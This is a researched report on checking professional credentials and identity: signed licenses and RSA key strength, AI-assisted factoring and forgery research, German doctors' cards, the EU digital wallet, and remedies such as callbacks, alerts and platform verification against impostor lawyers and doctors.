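All of this works only if nobody else can work out the issuer's private key. In March 1999, the Netscape browser's list of trusted issuers included a 512-bit RSA key from E-Certify, a Canadian certificate authority. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes factoring that key on a desktop computer. Anyone with the two factors can rebuild the private key and sign new certificates in E-Certify's name. Netscape removed the key in 2002, so current browsers would reject those certificates, but a computer that still used the old list would accept them.

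Larger keys are also being broken. On September 3, 2026, a team at the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using about $400,000 of computing, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Both efforts used an old factoring method, with AI speeding up the engineering.

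*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* estimates that factoring a 1024-bit key would now take about $30 million of computing, and that a 2048-bit key is still about 10¹¹ times out of reach. Besides large keys, issuers need software that chooses each key's two factors well, because Hittmeir (2026), in *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA*, gives a faster way to factor a key when they are close together.

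#### Google DeepMind and 1024-bit signatures

A forger can sometimes produce a valid signature without factoring the key. With the toy key, the board's signature on 4 is 16 and its signature on 5 is 14. Their product, 16 × 14 mod 33 = 26, is a valid signature on 4 × 5 = 20, because 26³ mod 33 = 20. Someone who can get the board's signing machine to sign numbers of their choice can therefore forge a signature on a number it never signed, without learning the private key.

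In September 2026, researchers used a far more elaborate attack of this kind to forge a signature from a 1024-bit key, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*. In November, Google DeepMind and cryptographers from the University of California San Diego and Inria, a French research institute, published a paper reporting that two AI agents had repeated the attack on the same key. The agents' forgery took the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, compared with 1,380 for the earlier one, according to Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). Factoring the key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to one million core-years, or at least 1,200 times as much work.

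The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own errors. They finished in under four days, while the earlier experiment took five months. Most of the improvement came from better code and organization, not a new way of breaking RSA. The agents also attacked a software imitation of a signing device, whereas the September group used real hardware.

The attack needs about four billion signatures on data that the attacker chooses. A device that signed 1,000 requests a second would take about 46 days to produce them, and a licensing board that checked its logs should notice the activity. The board can also have the signing device calculate the digest itself instead of accepting a number from outside. Antipov says the attack does not apply to devices that work this way.

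A second DeepMind paper describes a cheaper way to factor many 1024-bit keys. After shared preparation that costs about as much as breaking one key, each further key would cost about a thirtieth of that. If the $30 million estimate is right, 100 keys would cost about $130 million instead of $3 billion. DeepMind estimated this saving with a mathematical model and has not yet implemented the method.

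#### Old certificates

NIST has long barred new signatures with 1024-bit keys, but it still allows verifiers to check old ones. This is safe only if the signature really is old. Someone who factored a university's retired key could sign a diploma today and date it 2008, and verification software would find a valid signature with a believable date.

A retired key is less vulnerable to forgery through the signing device, because the device should no longer accept requests. Factoring is still a threat because it needs only the public key, which anyone may have kept. It would cost far more than a single forged diploma could bring in, but one factored key can sign any number of them. The Florida nursing schools sold diplomas for nearly $15,000 each, and at that price a forger would recover a $30 million factoring cost after selling about 2,000.

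An issuer that still has its original records can re-sign old certificates with a stronger key. Until it does, anyone relying on a certificate with a 1024-bit signature should confirm the qualification directly with the issuer, much as they would for a paper diploma. A trusted timestamp with a stronger signature, made before forging 1024-bit signatures became feasible, would also show that the certificate is not a recent forgery.

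The DeepMind work is no reason to distrust current licenses. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. TechSpot notes that the September technique lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses, but Antipov reports no practical attack on them. Many newer credentials, including mobile driver's licenses, use elliptic-curve signatures instead of RSA, so this attack doesn't affect them.

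#### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would threaten both methods. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break a 2048-bit RSA key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to below one million, with a running time of less than a week. No existing machine comes close, but newer results suggest that elliptic-curve keys may also be at risk sooner than many scientists expected, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

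Replacement methods exist, but AI is now finding weaknesses in some of them. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Doubling HAWK's key size would remove much of its appeal. In late November 2026, the company also published a theoretical quantum attack on ML-DSA, a signature standard that governments are already adopting. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it is useless in practice.

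On December 2, US security agencies urged organizations to switch to quantum-resistant methods sooner, but said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the federal government's own deadline is now 2030, down from 2035. Findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those findings are unpublished, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious they are. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

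For credentials, the main question is how quickly an issuer can replace its signatures. A phone can download a newly signed license overnight. A passport issued today may be valid until 2036, and the country can't easily replace the signature on its chip. Issuers of long-lasting credentials can follow the advice of the cryptographers' panel that reviewed Anthropic's results and combine two methods based on different mathematics. A forger would then have to break both, if the relying party's software requires both signatures.

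### What a valid signature can't stop

A signature proves that the issuer approved the data, but the data may still be false. The woman who used false transcripts to get a New Mexico nursing license would have received a valid signed license in June 2024. A status list could have shown the license as invalid only from late November, when she surrendered it.

The holder's key identifies a phone, not a person. A thief who knows the passcode may be able to use the license, and a nurse can lend her phone to an unlicensed friend and share the passcode. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan helps against thieves, but the nurse can still add her friend's fingerprint to the phone. An employer who meets the applicant can compare their face with a signed photo. A professional license with no photo needs to be linked to an ID that has one.

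An impostor may also be able to relay a genuine session. Suppose a client on a video call asks a supposed lawyer to prove that she is licensed:

1. The client's software produces a challenge.
2. The impostor forwards it to the real lawyer, in a message that claims to be a routine check by the bar.
3. The real lawyer approves the request, and her phone signs the challenge.
4. The impostor sends the answer back to the client, whose software reports a valid license.

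Every signature is genuine even though the person on the call is not the lawyer. The lawyer's phone can help by showing her who is asking and including that name in what it signs. If the request names a client she doesn't recognize, she can refuse. If the impostor substitutes the bar's name, the client's software will reject the response because it names the bar instead of the client. This protection fails if the lawyer approves the request without reading it. In person, a short-range connection makes relaying harder, though equipment can extend the range.

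The relying party's software can be fake too. An impostor might send a client a link to a "license checker" that shows a green tick for every license. Signatures can't prevent this, because the fake app never checks them. The client should get the app from the issuer or another independent source.

Signatures also offer no protection when the relying party accepts a picture of the credential. A screenshot of a mobile license contains no signature that software can check, and an impostor can generate a fake screenshot as easily as a picture of a plastic card. If a hospital accepts screenshots whenever an applicant's phone isn't working, an impostor only has to claim that theirs is broken. The hospital would do better to postpone the check, or to search the register itself and make a callback.

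## Signed credentials in use: professional cards, driver's licenses and wallets

The largest working systems of signed professional credentials serve institutions rather than clients. A German pharmacy's software can check that a doctor signed a prescription, but the patient can't use the same system to check the doctor. Phone-based IDs are reaching the public more slowly, and so far they mostly prove the holder's name or age.

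### Germany's card for doctors

German doctors use a chip card called the electronic health professional card, or eHBA. They use it to log in to the national health network and to put legally binding signatures on prescriptions and other medical documents. The card is valid for at most five years, according to *Achtung Ablauf der elektronischen Arztausweise*, a notice from the state medical chamber Ärztekammer Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. The state chambers approve applications, and specialized companies make the cards.

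Doctors in Germany held 229,046 professional cards in early March 2024, according to *eHBA-Reporting* (2024) from the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer). About 80% of doctors in outpatient practices had one, compared with 41% of hospital doctors. The gap is unsurprising, since outpatient doctors write most of the prescriptions that pharmacies fill. Both shares have probably risen since then. Germany had 446,120 working doctors at the end of 2025, according to the association's *Ärztestatistik 2025*.

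Use of electronic prescriptions grew quickly once doctors had to use them. Patients had redeemed about 18 million by the end of 2023, then redeemed more than 540 million in 2024, according to McKinsey's *E-Health Monitor 2025* (2025). These prescriptions need a signature that could not be produced with a list of doctors' license numbers and a telephone, the method alleged against Rodney Greer.

#### Replacing the cards

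Germany has also shown how hard it is to replace signatures stored on plastic cards. Its health network was moving from RSA to elliptic-curve signatures, and doctors with older cards were supposed to exchange them by the end of 2025. Manufacturers could not keep up. At one provider, doctors who had already applied waited through a stoppage of several months, according to the Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*. Regulators extended the deadline to June 30, 2026, and the old cards were due to be deactivated automatically the next day (Bayerisches Ärzteblatt, 2026).

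Some of the newer cards also had problems. Researchers had found a vulnerability in certain Infineon chips, and about 50,000 cards needed replacing, according to a Hessian Medical Association figure in heise online's *Exchange campaign is a sign of non-functioning technology*. Some were only a few months old. On February 18, 2026, the provider Medisign had to stop issuing cards because it had left an RSA key active on them after the cutoff date. Medisign said this was a compatibility problem, not a security risk.

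In mid-2025, manufacturers kept issuing some cards that doctors would soon have to exchange. One manufacturer, SHC+Care, told heise online that users were never at risk and that stopping completely would have endangered medical practices, because several of the four certified providers were affected. This defense is self-interested, but canceling a suspect card to protect against forgery does also stop a genuine doctor from signing prescriptions until a new card arrives.

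### French doctors and European lawyers

France issues its health professional card, the CPS, free of charge to doctors when they register with their professional body. A phone version, the e-CPS, lets them log in to health services without a card reader. French electronic prescriptions carry a QR code, which a pharmacist scans to compare the paper copy with a record held by the national health insurer. As in Germany, the pharmacist does this check without involving the patient.

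European lawyers also have a common identity card, designed by the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) and issued by national bars. Lawyers can use it to identify themselves at courts abroad, including the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Some bars add a chip for electronic signatures, but the common design mainly helps someone looking at the physical card. A photo of the card sent to a client over WhatsApp is no more trustworthy than a photo of an American bar card.

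German lawyers use chip cards to open an official electronic mailbox, through which they exchange documents with courts. In December 2017 a researcher found that the mailbox software came with a private key that should have stayed secret. The Federal Bar then told lawyers to install a replacement certificate, but the software contained that certificate's private key too. Anyone who extracted it could have made fake websites that lawyers' computers would trust. Although the lawyers' cards had not failed, the software was unsafe, and the Federal Bar took the system offline until September 2018.

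### Prescribing controlled drugs in the United States

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has allowed electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids, since 2010. To sign one, a prescriber must use two of three things:

- something they know, such as a password
- a physical characteristic, such as a fingerprint
- a token, a device separate from the computer they are using

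An approved company or, for hospital staff, the hospital's credentialing office must first confirm the prescriber's identity. It then takes two people to give the prescriber access to the signing software, which makes it harder for one dishonest employee to enroll an impostor.

The key that signs a prescription may belong to the software instead of the prescriber. In that case, a valid signature shows that the software accepted the two authentication factors, and the pharmacy depends on whoever enrolled the prescriber to have checked their identity. An impostor with a doctor's stolen records might pass a remote identity check and receive a working token in the doctor's name.

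The rule wouldn't have stopped the scheme prosecutors describe in the Greer case, because GLP-1 drugs are not controlled substances and a pharmacy can accept an order for them by telephone. Federal law also allows telephone prescriptions for many less tightly controlled drugs. The strongest identity checks apply only to addictive drugs, although expensive ones can be just as attractive to a thief.

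### American licensing boards

No US bar, medical board or nursing board appears to offer a signed license that an ordinary client can check with independent software. Illinois announced a pilot in 2017 for sharing medical license data on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The Federation of State Medical Boards also tried issuing digital credentials that used a blockchain. These projects showed that a blockchain could carry a medical credential, but neither led to a license that patients now use.

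Boards have had little reason to issue signed licenses tied to the holder's phone. A hospital can already search Nursys or order a file from the Federation, and a client can search the register for free. A signed license would help link the credential to the person presenting it, which a register does not do. This would mainly benefit clients and pharmacies, but the board would have to pay for issuing, replacing and revoking the licenses.

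### Driver's licenses on phones and signed barcodes

American drivers have better access to signed credentials than American professionals do. Louisiana introduced a digital license in 2018, and by 2025 more than a dozen states offered mobile licenses. California started a pilot in 2023, limited to 1.5 million people. Airport security accepts many of these licenses, though travelers are told to bring the plastic card as well. AAMVA, the motor vehicle departments' association, distributes the states' public keys, so a business does not have to collect them from each state.

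In October 2025, California also became the first state to put a digital signature in one of the two barcodes on the back of its plastic licenses. The signature exposes invented or altered details on new cards, but not a copied barcode.

Many unsigned California licenses will stay valid until about 2030, because licenses normally last five years and drivers did not have to replace theirs early. Until then, a missing signature on a card in the old design does not show that the card is fake, so a forger can avoid the signature check by imitating that design. A bank can reduce this risk by comparing the card's issue date with the date California introduced signed cards, and by asking for more evidence when a card is unsigned.

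Neither kind of license shows the driver's profession, so a hospital would still have to search nursing records for the name and birth date that the license confirms.

### The European wallet

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app for identifying yourself, signing documents and presenting signed credentials across the European Union. Each of the 27 member states must make at least one wallet available within 24 months of the first detailed rules, which took effect on December 24, 2024, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). Public online services that require electronic identification must accept the wallets from the end of 2026. Some private services, in fields such as banking and healthcare, must accept them a year later.

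Most states will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that only three had delivered. In December, Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

The two statements are probably based on different standards. The three states Euronews counted are likely France, Italy and Denmark, which have apps in public use but have not completed the formal EU notification. Denmark's app doesn't yet have all the functions of an EU wallet. RIA also reports that three states had applied for official approval by May 2026 and were expected to have certified wallets by the end of the year.

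Certification has been a problem throughout. The EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026 and that it did not expect a security standard by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. Daily Baltic reported in December that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements.

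| Country | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | National app in public use, EU notification pending |
| Italy | Public app and accredited private wallets in use, EU notification pending |
| Denmark | App for proving age and identity in public use, EU notification pending |
| Germany | Launch planned for January 2, 2027, with the national ID card only |
| Poland | National app with nearly 10 million users, EU functions still to come |
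| Sweden | First version due on a test platform in December 2026 |
| Latvia | Launch expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Estonia | Tender opened in May 2026, contract could take about a year |

Romania is harder to classify. Liang (2026) reported in *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* that the country had launched an app called ROWallet, but a month earlier its EU wallet project was still in a closed pilot.

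Germany plans to launch its app, d-you, only nine days after the deadline. About 40 partners from business, research and government plan to offer services for it at launch, according to Reuters' *Wildberger* (2026). The launch date had not changed by late November, when IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026) described how banks might use the app to identify customers.

The app will start small, however, with driver's licenses added after the ID card (Leisegang, 2026, *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*). The federal cybersecurity office planned to publish the app's technical guideline at the end of 2026, only days before the launch. In September, the developers were still looking for outside security specialists. The government has said it could postpone the launch if security risks remain.

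The wallet is more promising for checking professionals than its first contents suggest. The EU regulation lists professional qualifications and licenses among the facts that approved providers must be able to check against official records. It also requires wallets to let two people authenticate each other and exchange credentials. A client could eventually check a lawyer this way, but only after the bar, or a provider relying on its records, has added the license to the lawyer's wallet.

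### Genuine cards for the wrong people

In December 2019, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that they had obtained genuine credentials for the health network in other people's names. These included a doctor's card, a practice's card and a patient's insurance card. They exploited weak checks in the ordering process, and the companies made and delivered valid cards, so they did not break any signature.

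Every signature on such a card would be valid, because the issuer had linked the doctor's name to a key held by someone else. A pharmacy could not detect this from a prescription. The researchers needed only personal details and knowledge of the ordering process, and did not need AI. Gematik, the company responsible for the network, halted the issue of some cards while providers tightened their procedures.

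The club's later findings followed the same pattern. In August 2022 Martin Tschirsich, one of the 2019 researchers, got past video identification services using open-source software and red watercolor paint. He combined parts of different ID cards in the video and gained access to a volunteer's electronic patient record. Gematik told health insurers to stop using video identification. Tschirsich edited the images without generative AI, which has since made convincing video easier to produce.

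In December 2024, shortly before Germany introduced a new patient record, Tschirsich and Bianca Kastl showed further weaknesses. Someone could buy used equipment that still contained a practice's card, or persuade an insurer to send a patient's card to the wrong person. Anyone with access to a practice's connection could also open patients' files without their cards, because the system did not require proof that a card was present. Gematik replied that such attacks were technically possible but unlikely in practice, and promised extra protection before the national launch.

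About 300 practices, pharmacies and hospitals tested the record in early 2025, and many technical and security problems appeared, according to the Bundesärztekammer. At the end of April, as the national rollout began, the club reported that it had bypassed one of the new protections by using electronic substitutes for insurance cards. Gematik suspended the use of those substitutes.

The repeated fixes are evidence that outside testing works, but each came after someone demonstrated an attack. An issuer can look for such weaknesses earlier by trying to order a card under a false name. It can also send a notice to the doctor's existing address whenever someone orders a card, and require the applicant to show an ID whose chip the issuer can check.

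#### Taking over an account

An attacker can also take over a professional's existing account. In 2022 France's health insurer disclosed that attackers had entered the accounts of 19 health professionals, most of them pharmacists, after compromising their email. They obtained personal data on about 510,000 insured people, an average of nearly 27,000 per account. They did not write prescriptions, but the same kind of access to a prescribing account could let an attacker do so. The insurer blocked the accounts and filed a criminal complaint.

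France already had a card that could have proved who was logging in. But a strong credential gives little protection if the account also accepts an emailed password reset. Providers need to treat a request for a new password, phone or token as seriously as the first application, because an impostor can use any of these requests to take the real holder's place.

### Who can see each use

Whether the government can tell when people use their digital IDs, a common fear, depends on the design. If the checker's software requests the data from the issuer's server, the issuer learns that someone is checking the license and can record when. The international standard for mobile licenses allows this. In June 2025 American civil liberties groups and security experts issued a joint statement, "No Phone Home", opposing any system that reports such checks to the issuer.

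If the holder's phone sends the signed data directly and the checker downloads a whole status list, the issuer doesn't learn whose license the checker is verifying. EU law requires the wallet's technical design to prevent issuers from tracking how people use their credentials. Digital rights groups say the safeguards are not ready and the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Germany's digital ministry rejects privacy and security experts' concerns about d-you.

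German experts also object to giving websites signed data. The country's existing ID card instead sends data over a secure connection, so a website can tell that the data came from a genuine card but has no signature to prove this to anyone else. If a website stores signed data and criminals steal its database, buyers can confirm that each name and birth date is real, which makes the stolen data more valuable.

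This objection is serious for national ID cards but much weaker for professional licenses, since the register already publishes the lawyer's name and status. A signed copy could also help a defrauded client prove later what the supposed lawyer had shown them. Designers could use signatures for the license and a secure connection for private identity details.

### People without a phone, and the cost of going back to paper

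The EU wallet is voluntary and generally free, and people can keep using other forms of electronic ID, according to RIA. People without a suitable phone should therefore keep their access to services, as long as the alternatives remain practical. For ID card users, that includes having an office within reasonable distance.

An immigrant whose passport has expired may be unable to get a wallet, but could still use a well-designed system to check a lawyer's license, because the client needs only the issuer's public key and software to read the license. If the software requires clients to prove who they are too, it will exclude some of the people impostors most often target.

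Professionals can't avoid the costs so easily. Sibylle Steiner of the National Association of Statutory Health Insurance Physicians told heise online that practices had spent "a lot of time and money" on Germany's change of encryption, and that doctors also faced constant outages. The provider D-Trust promised to replace its cards with faulty chips for free, but free replacements don't make up for the time doctors lose. At the 2026 national doctors' congress, Machka, Buchmann and colleagues (2026) proposed a motion asking the Bundesärztekammer to press the authorities and card providers over the card exchange.

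Outages are also a reason to keep weaker methods available. McKinsey found that about half of German practices still use paper prescriptions alongside electronic ones, partly because of technical problems and partly because the electronic version did not yet work for home and nursing care. A patient should not go without insulin because a doctor's card has expired. But if pharmacies treat every paper prescription as routine, a forger can bypass the electronic system. For costly or dangerous drugs, the pharmacist can accept paper after a callback to the practice.

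## What institutions can change: callbacks, alerts, platform rules and law

In a callback, the relying party ends the conversation, finds the professional in the public register and calls the number listed there. An impostor who has copied a lawyer's name, photo and bar number controls only the accounts he set up himself. The listed number reaches the real lawyer's office, so the call can expose a stolen identity that would pass a register search. Callbacks don't require a card reader, an app or a new law.

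### Calling the listed office

A client who calls a lawyer's office to check someone's identity has to ask whether the lawyer is the person messaging her. Suppose someone claiming to be a lawyer named Laura Reyes has been messaging Elena on WhatsApp and wants $900 through Zelle by five o'clock. Elena types the state bar's web address into her browser, finds Laura Reyes and calls her office. If Elena asks only whether Laura Reyes is a lawyer there, the receptionist will truthfully say yes, and Elena may go on to pay the impostor.

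Elena gives the receptionist her name and asks whether Reyes represents her. The receptionist finds no file. Elena reads out the WhatsApp number, and the receptionist says it does not belong to the office. Elena now knows not to pay, and the office has learned that someone is using Reyes's name.

If the receptionist had found a file, Elena could have asked Reyes to send the word "maple" to their WhatsApp chat while they were on the phone. An impostor who couldn't hear the call would not know what to send.

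The evidence for callbacks comes from individual cases, and there seems to be no controlled test. The Space Coast Rocket reported that three victims contacted Andrea Jacoski, associate director of the Miami immigration clinic, in a single week. Such calls show that contacting the real lawyer exposes the fraud, but many victims call only after paying. One person in Colorado missed an immigration hearing after a scammer claimed that $500 would buy a new date.

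Getting more clients to call the listed office before paying would probably help more than perfecting the register. Suppose, with invented figures, that impostors using real lawyers' names approach 1,000 people, 300 of those people call the listed office before paying, and 80% of the calls get through. Callbacks then protect 240 people. Connecting every call would raise that to 300, while doubling the number of callers would raise it to 480.

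The impersonated lawyer bears much of the burden. Angel Leal told WLRN that one or two people in his office spend all day answering calls from people who have been defrauded. He also shut down all of his firm's WhatsApp channels, so his real clients lost a way to reach him. A bar could take on some of this work by running a telephone line with interpreters, which would also help clients who don't speak the law office's language.

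### When a callback fails

The phone number on the register may be out of date, which is an old problem. *Lawyers' Identities Being Used For Fake Websites and Solicitations* (FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center, 2012) describes a fake law firm website that used the maiden name, former office address and parts of the biography of a Texas attorney who had not practiced in years. If her old office number was disconnected, a client who called it would have learned nothing, and one who compared addresses might have found a match.

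A lookalike register is more dangerous because it can list the impostor's own number. The impostor can then answer as the receptionist and confirm everything. The same thing can happen on the real register if someone has changed the contact details, as in Kenya. A bar can reduce the risk from lookalikes by printing one short web address on every notice it publishes. It can reduce the risk of tampering by checking the identity of anyone who asks to change a number.

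The most common problem with callbacks is probably that nobody answers the phone. A small law office may not return a call for a day, while the impostor demands money within the hour. The client should delay the payment, because an unreturned call doesn't show whether the request is real. If the office still doesn't respond, the client can visit it or ask the bar for another way to reach the lawyer.

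W. L., an Ecuadorian asylum seeker in New Jersey, clicked on a Facebook post that used the name of Catholic Charities. A supposed lawyer from a Texas firm then pressed him for a photo of his passport, according to *New York Prosecutors Warn of Rising Facebook and WhatsApp Scams Targeting Immigrants* (Ojeda, 2026). The urgency made W. L. suspicious, and he stopped replying without first making a callback. Documented, the news site that published his story, found that the firm's directory did not list the lawyer. W. L. planned to visit the nearest Catholic Charities office in person.

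A callback also cannot show whether a genuine lawyer will do good work. Alexandra Lozano, who promised immigrants that they could get legal status without leaving the country, held a Washington license until she surrendered it in May 2026. Someone who called her listed office before then would have reached the right firm. Krajelis reports that two lawsuits by former clients are pending against her.

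### Alerts to clients, employers and owners

A callback depends on someone becoming suspicious. Alerts can reach people who suspect nothing yet, but each kind has a different trigger and different gaps.

| Notice | Who receives it | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on a Florida lawyer's profile | Anyone who opens the profile | The bar learns of an impersonation | Thefts that nobody has reported, and clients who never search |
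| Account-change notice | The license holder, at the old contact details | Someone asks to change an email address, phone number or password | Holders whose old details no longer work |
| Nursys e-Notify | Employers and schools | A nursing board enters a change in license status or discipline | Impostors using a license in good standing |
| Land record alert | An owner who has signed up | The county records a document under the owner's name | Dead owners, and forgeries that nobody records |

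The Florida Bar can place a temporary alert on a member's profile, as it has on Leal's, telling anyone with doubts to contact the lawyer directly. This fixes a serious weakness of register searches, because a client who looks up a stolen bar number now sees a warning next to the real lawyer's good standing. By contrast, when a lawyer reports identity theft in California, the State Bar puts an internal note in its records, which doesn't help a client searching the public profile.

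An alert may also put off some of the lawyer's real clients, and impostors can switch to any of the Florida Bar's more than 115,000 other members. A bar could avoid both problems by advising clients on every profile to call the listed office before they pay. This would cost little and would not depend on anyone reporting a theft.

Warnings that describe a scammer's habits go out of date faster than advice to call the listed office. After the American Bar Association publicly said that it never charges for its services, scammers relabeled their contracts "pro bono" and added invented expenses, including "flight risk" premiums. They still collected thousands of dollars, according to The Space Coast Rocket. The advice to call would have worked against both versions of the scam.

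Notifying holders of requested account changes protects the register itself. If the Law Society of Kenya had emailed Brian Mwenda Ntwiga when someone asked to change his account details, he could have objected before the impostor's picture appeared. The issuer should also delay the change for a few days to give the holder time to read the notice and object. A holder who really has lost access to an old email account will have to wait or bring identification to the office.

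Nursys e-Notify, a free service for employers and nursing schools, would have helped in the case of the Houston nurse who worked for more than four months after Texas revoked her license. The employer enrolls its nurses, and the service sends it changes in license status and public discipline as boards enter them, according to NCSBN. The service cannot report a problem before a board acts, so it would have warned the dialysis center in Lubbock only when New Mexico recorded the surrendered license. If an employer enrolls an impostor under a real nurse's license number, the notices will describe the real nurse.

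Many American counties offer a similar service for land, usually for free. The county emails owners when it records a document under their name. The deed is already on file by then, but a quick warning may let the owner challenge it before the thief resells the property or borrows against it. An alert would not have exposed the false claim on Graceland, because nobody recorded the deed of trust. In Hallandale Beach the registered owner was dead, so a relative would have had to sign up for alerts.

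### Hiding register data

The State Bar of California advises lawyers to list full contact information, so that people can compare it with what they have received and reach the real lawyer. Issuers could publish less because scammers harvest names and numbers from registers, but the public would then lose the details needed for a callback.

Hiding only the bar number would do less damage, because clients could still search by name, but it would also help less, because bar numbers appear on court filings and scammers already have many of them. A bar can slow harvesting by limiting how many entries one visitor can download, though this would hardly hinder a scammer who needs a single name.

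It makes more sense to hide details that relying parties use to test identity, such as a nurse's full birth date or part of a Social Security number. A lawyer's name, status and office telephone number should stay public. Hiding the register would not correct the underlying mistake of treating a public number as a password.

### Courts, website badges and advertisers

Some institutions can check a license when someone tries to use it. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the US immigration courts, requires lawyers to register and prove their identity before they represent clients there. A lawyer must also file a notice of appearance in each case. A client who has already paid a lawyer can ask the court whether the lawyer has filed one. If not, the client has reason to find out why before the next hearing.

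Registration makes it harder to appear in a real court under a stolen name, but it can't stop a staged hearing on Zoom, which never reaches the court's system. Registration also doesn't cover every immigration filing, because US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), a separate agency, decides many applications without a court. Jacoski warns that one stolen bar number could support fraudulent applications anywhere in the country.

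Clients can check their next hearing date through the courts' automated service, using the identification number on their immigration file. But scammers can use the service too if a client gives them the number, as W. L. did at the start of his conversation. A caller who knows the client's real hearing date may still be an impostor.

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority requires the law firms it regulates to show a digital badge on their websites. Clicking the badge opens a page from the regulator that confirms the firm's status. A scammer can copy the picture of the badge, but clicking the copy will not open a page from the regulator confirming the scammer's site. The check fails if the client never clicks the badge, or if the click leads to an imitation of the regulator's page. It also doesn't help a client who deals with the supposed lawyer only on WhatsApp.

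Social media companies could check lawyers before selling them advertisements. Google already requires advertisers of British financial services to show that the country's financial regulator has authorized them. For lawyers, a platform could send a code to the telephone number or email address on the bar register and run the advertisement only after the advertiser enters the code. The platform would make one callback on behalf of everyone who later saw the advertisement.

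This would probably not cost much per lawyer. At an assumed $10 each, checking all of The Florida Bar's members would cost a little over $1.15 million. Verification would stop scammers from using their own accounts to buy advertisements as invented lawyers or, in most cases, under stolen identities. It would not stop someone who had taken over a verified account, or cover ordinary posts and private messages, where many of these scams take place. A platform that checked only a passport and a payment card would learn who was buying the advertisement, but not whether that person was a lawyer.

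### What Meta and TikTok have done

In April 2026 Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about fake immigration lawyers on Facebook and WhatsApp, both owned by Meta. He said impostor accounts had led to tens of thousands of dollars in fraudulent transfers and that requests to remove false profiles had been declined (Katersky, 2026, *Facebook, WhatsApp should remove accounts that defraud users, Manhattan DA says*). His office was receiving about one complaint a month, and Ojeda reports that it later received three in a day.

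Bragg asked Meta for a tool that law enforcement agencies could use to report impostors directly. He also wanted the company to suspend suspect accounts and verify the stated locations of users claiming to represent legal organizations. Location checks would catch a careless scammer abroad, but software can make a phone in Cambodia appear to be in New York. The checks could also flag a genuine charity whose staff work remotely.

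Meta replied that impersonation violates its policies and that it was investing in AI to detect it. It said that in testing, this had reduced user reports about the most-impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. That is encouraging, but the number of reports doesn't show how many fake accounts remain or how much money people lose. Detection may also work less well for a local immigration lawyer, who may have only a handful of pictures online, than for a film star with thousands.

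About a week after the letter, Meta pledged to remove the accounts that Bragg's office had flagged, according to *Facebook to remove imposter accounts tied to immigration scams, DA's office says* (Katersky, 2026). By April 24, it had met with the office and begun removing them. In 2025, California's attorney general had also urged Meta to deal with investment scams, and in April 2026 he was still warning residents about fraudulent advertisements and deepfakes on its platforms, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians of Investment Scams* (2026).

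Mohammad Saleem took more than two years to get one large TikTok account impersonating him shut down. Rabiyah reports that TikTok deactivated another, which had more than 100,000 followers, around September 15, 2026, after a press inquiry. Most of the accounts that copied him were still active in October. TikTok says it does not allow impersonation and takes a "comprehensive approach" to scams.

These cases suggest that platforms respond faster to prosecutors and journalists than to the people whose identities scammers steal. Victims who can afford it pay others to keep reporting the fakes. Catholic Charities works with a law firm, and Leal hired a company that he says took down more than 6,600 fake videos and profiles in June 2026. He told WLRN that the more the company removes, the more appear.

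Faster removal can also take down the wrong account. If a platform removes every account that someone reports, a scammer can report the real lawyer. Before removing either account, the platform could ask both account holders to enter a code sent to the contact details on the register. The real lawyer can usually do this in minutes if the register entry is current.

### Deepfake doctors and impersonation law

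Fake advertisements use doctors' faces to sell supplements, unapproved devices and supposed cures. In Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem*, Sanjay Gupta, a surgeon and CNN's medical correspondent, says fakes promoting products such as an Alzheimer's cure have deceived even some people he knows. Gupta and Axios describe these as AI fakes, but the article mentions no forensic examination. Checking the register would confirm that a real doctor is licensed, but not whether that doctor endorsed the product.

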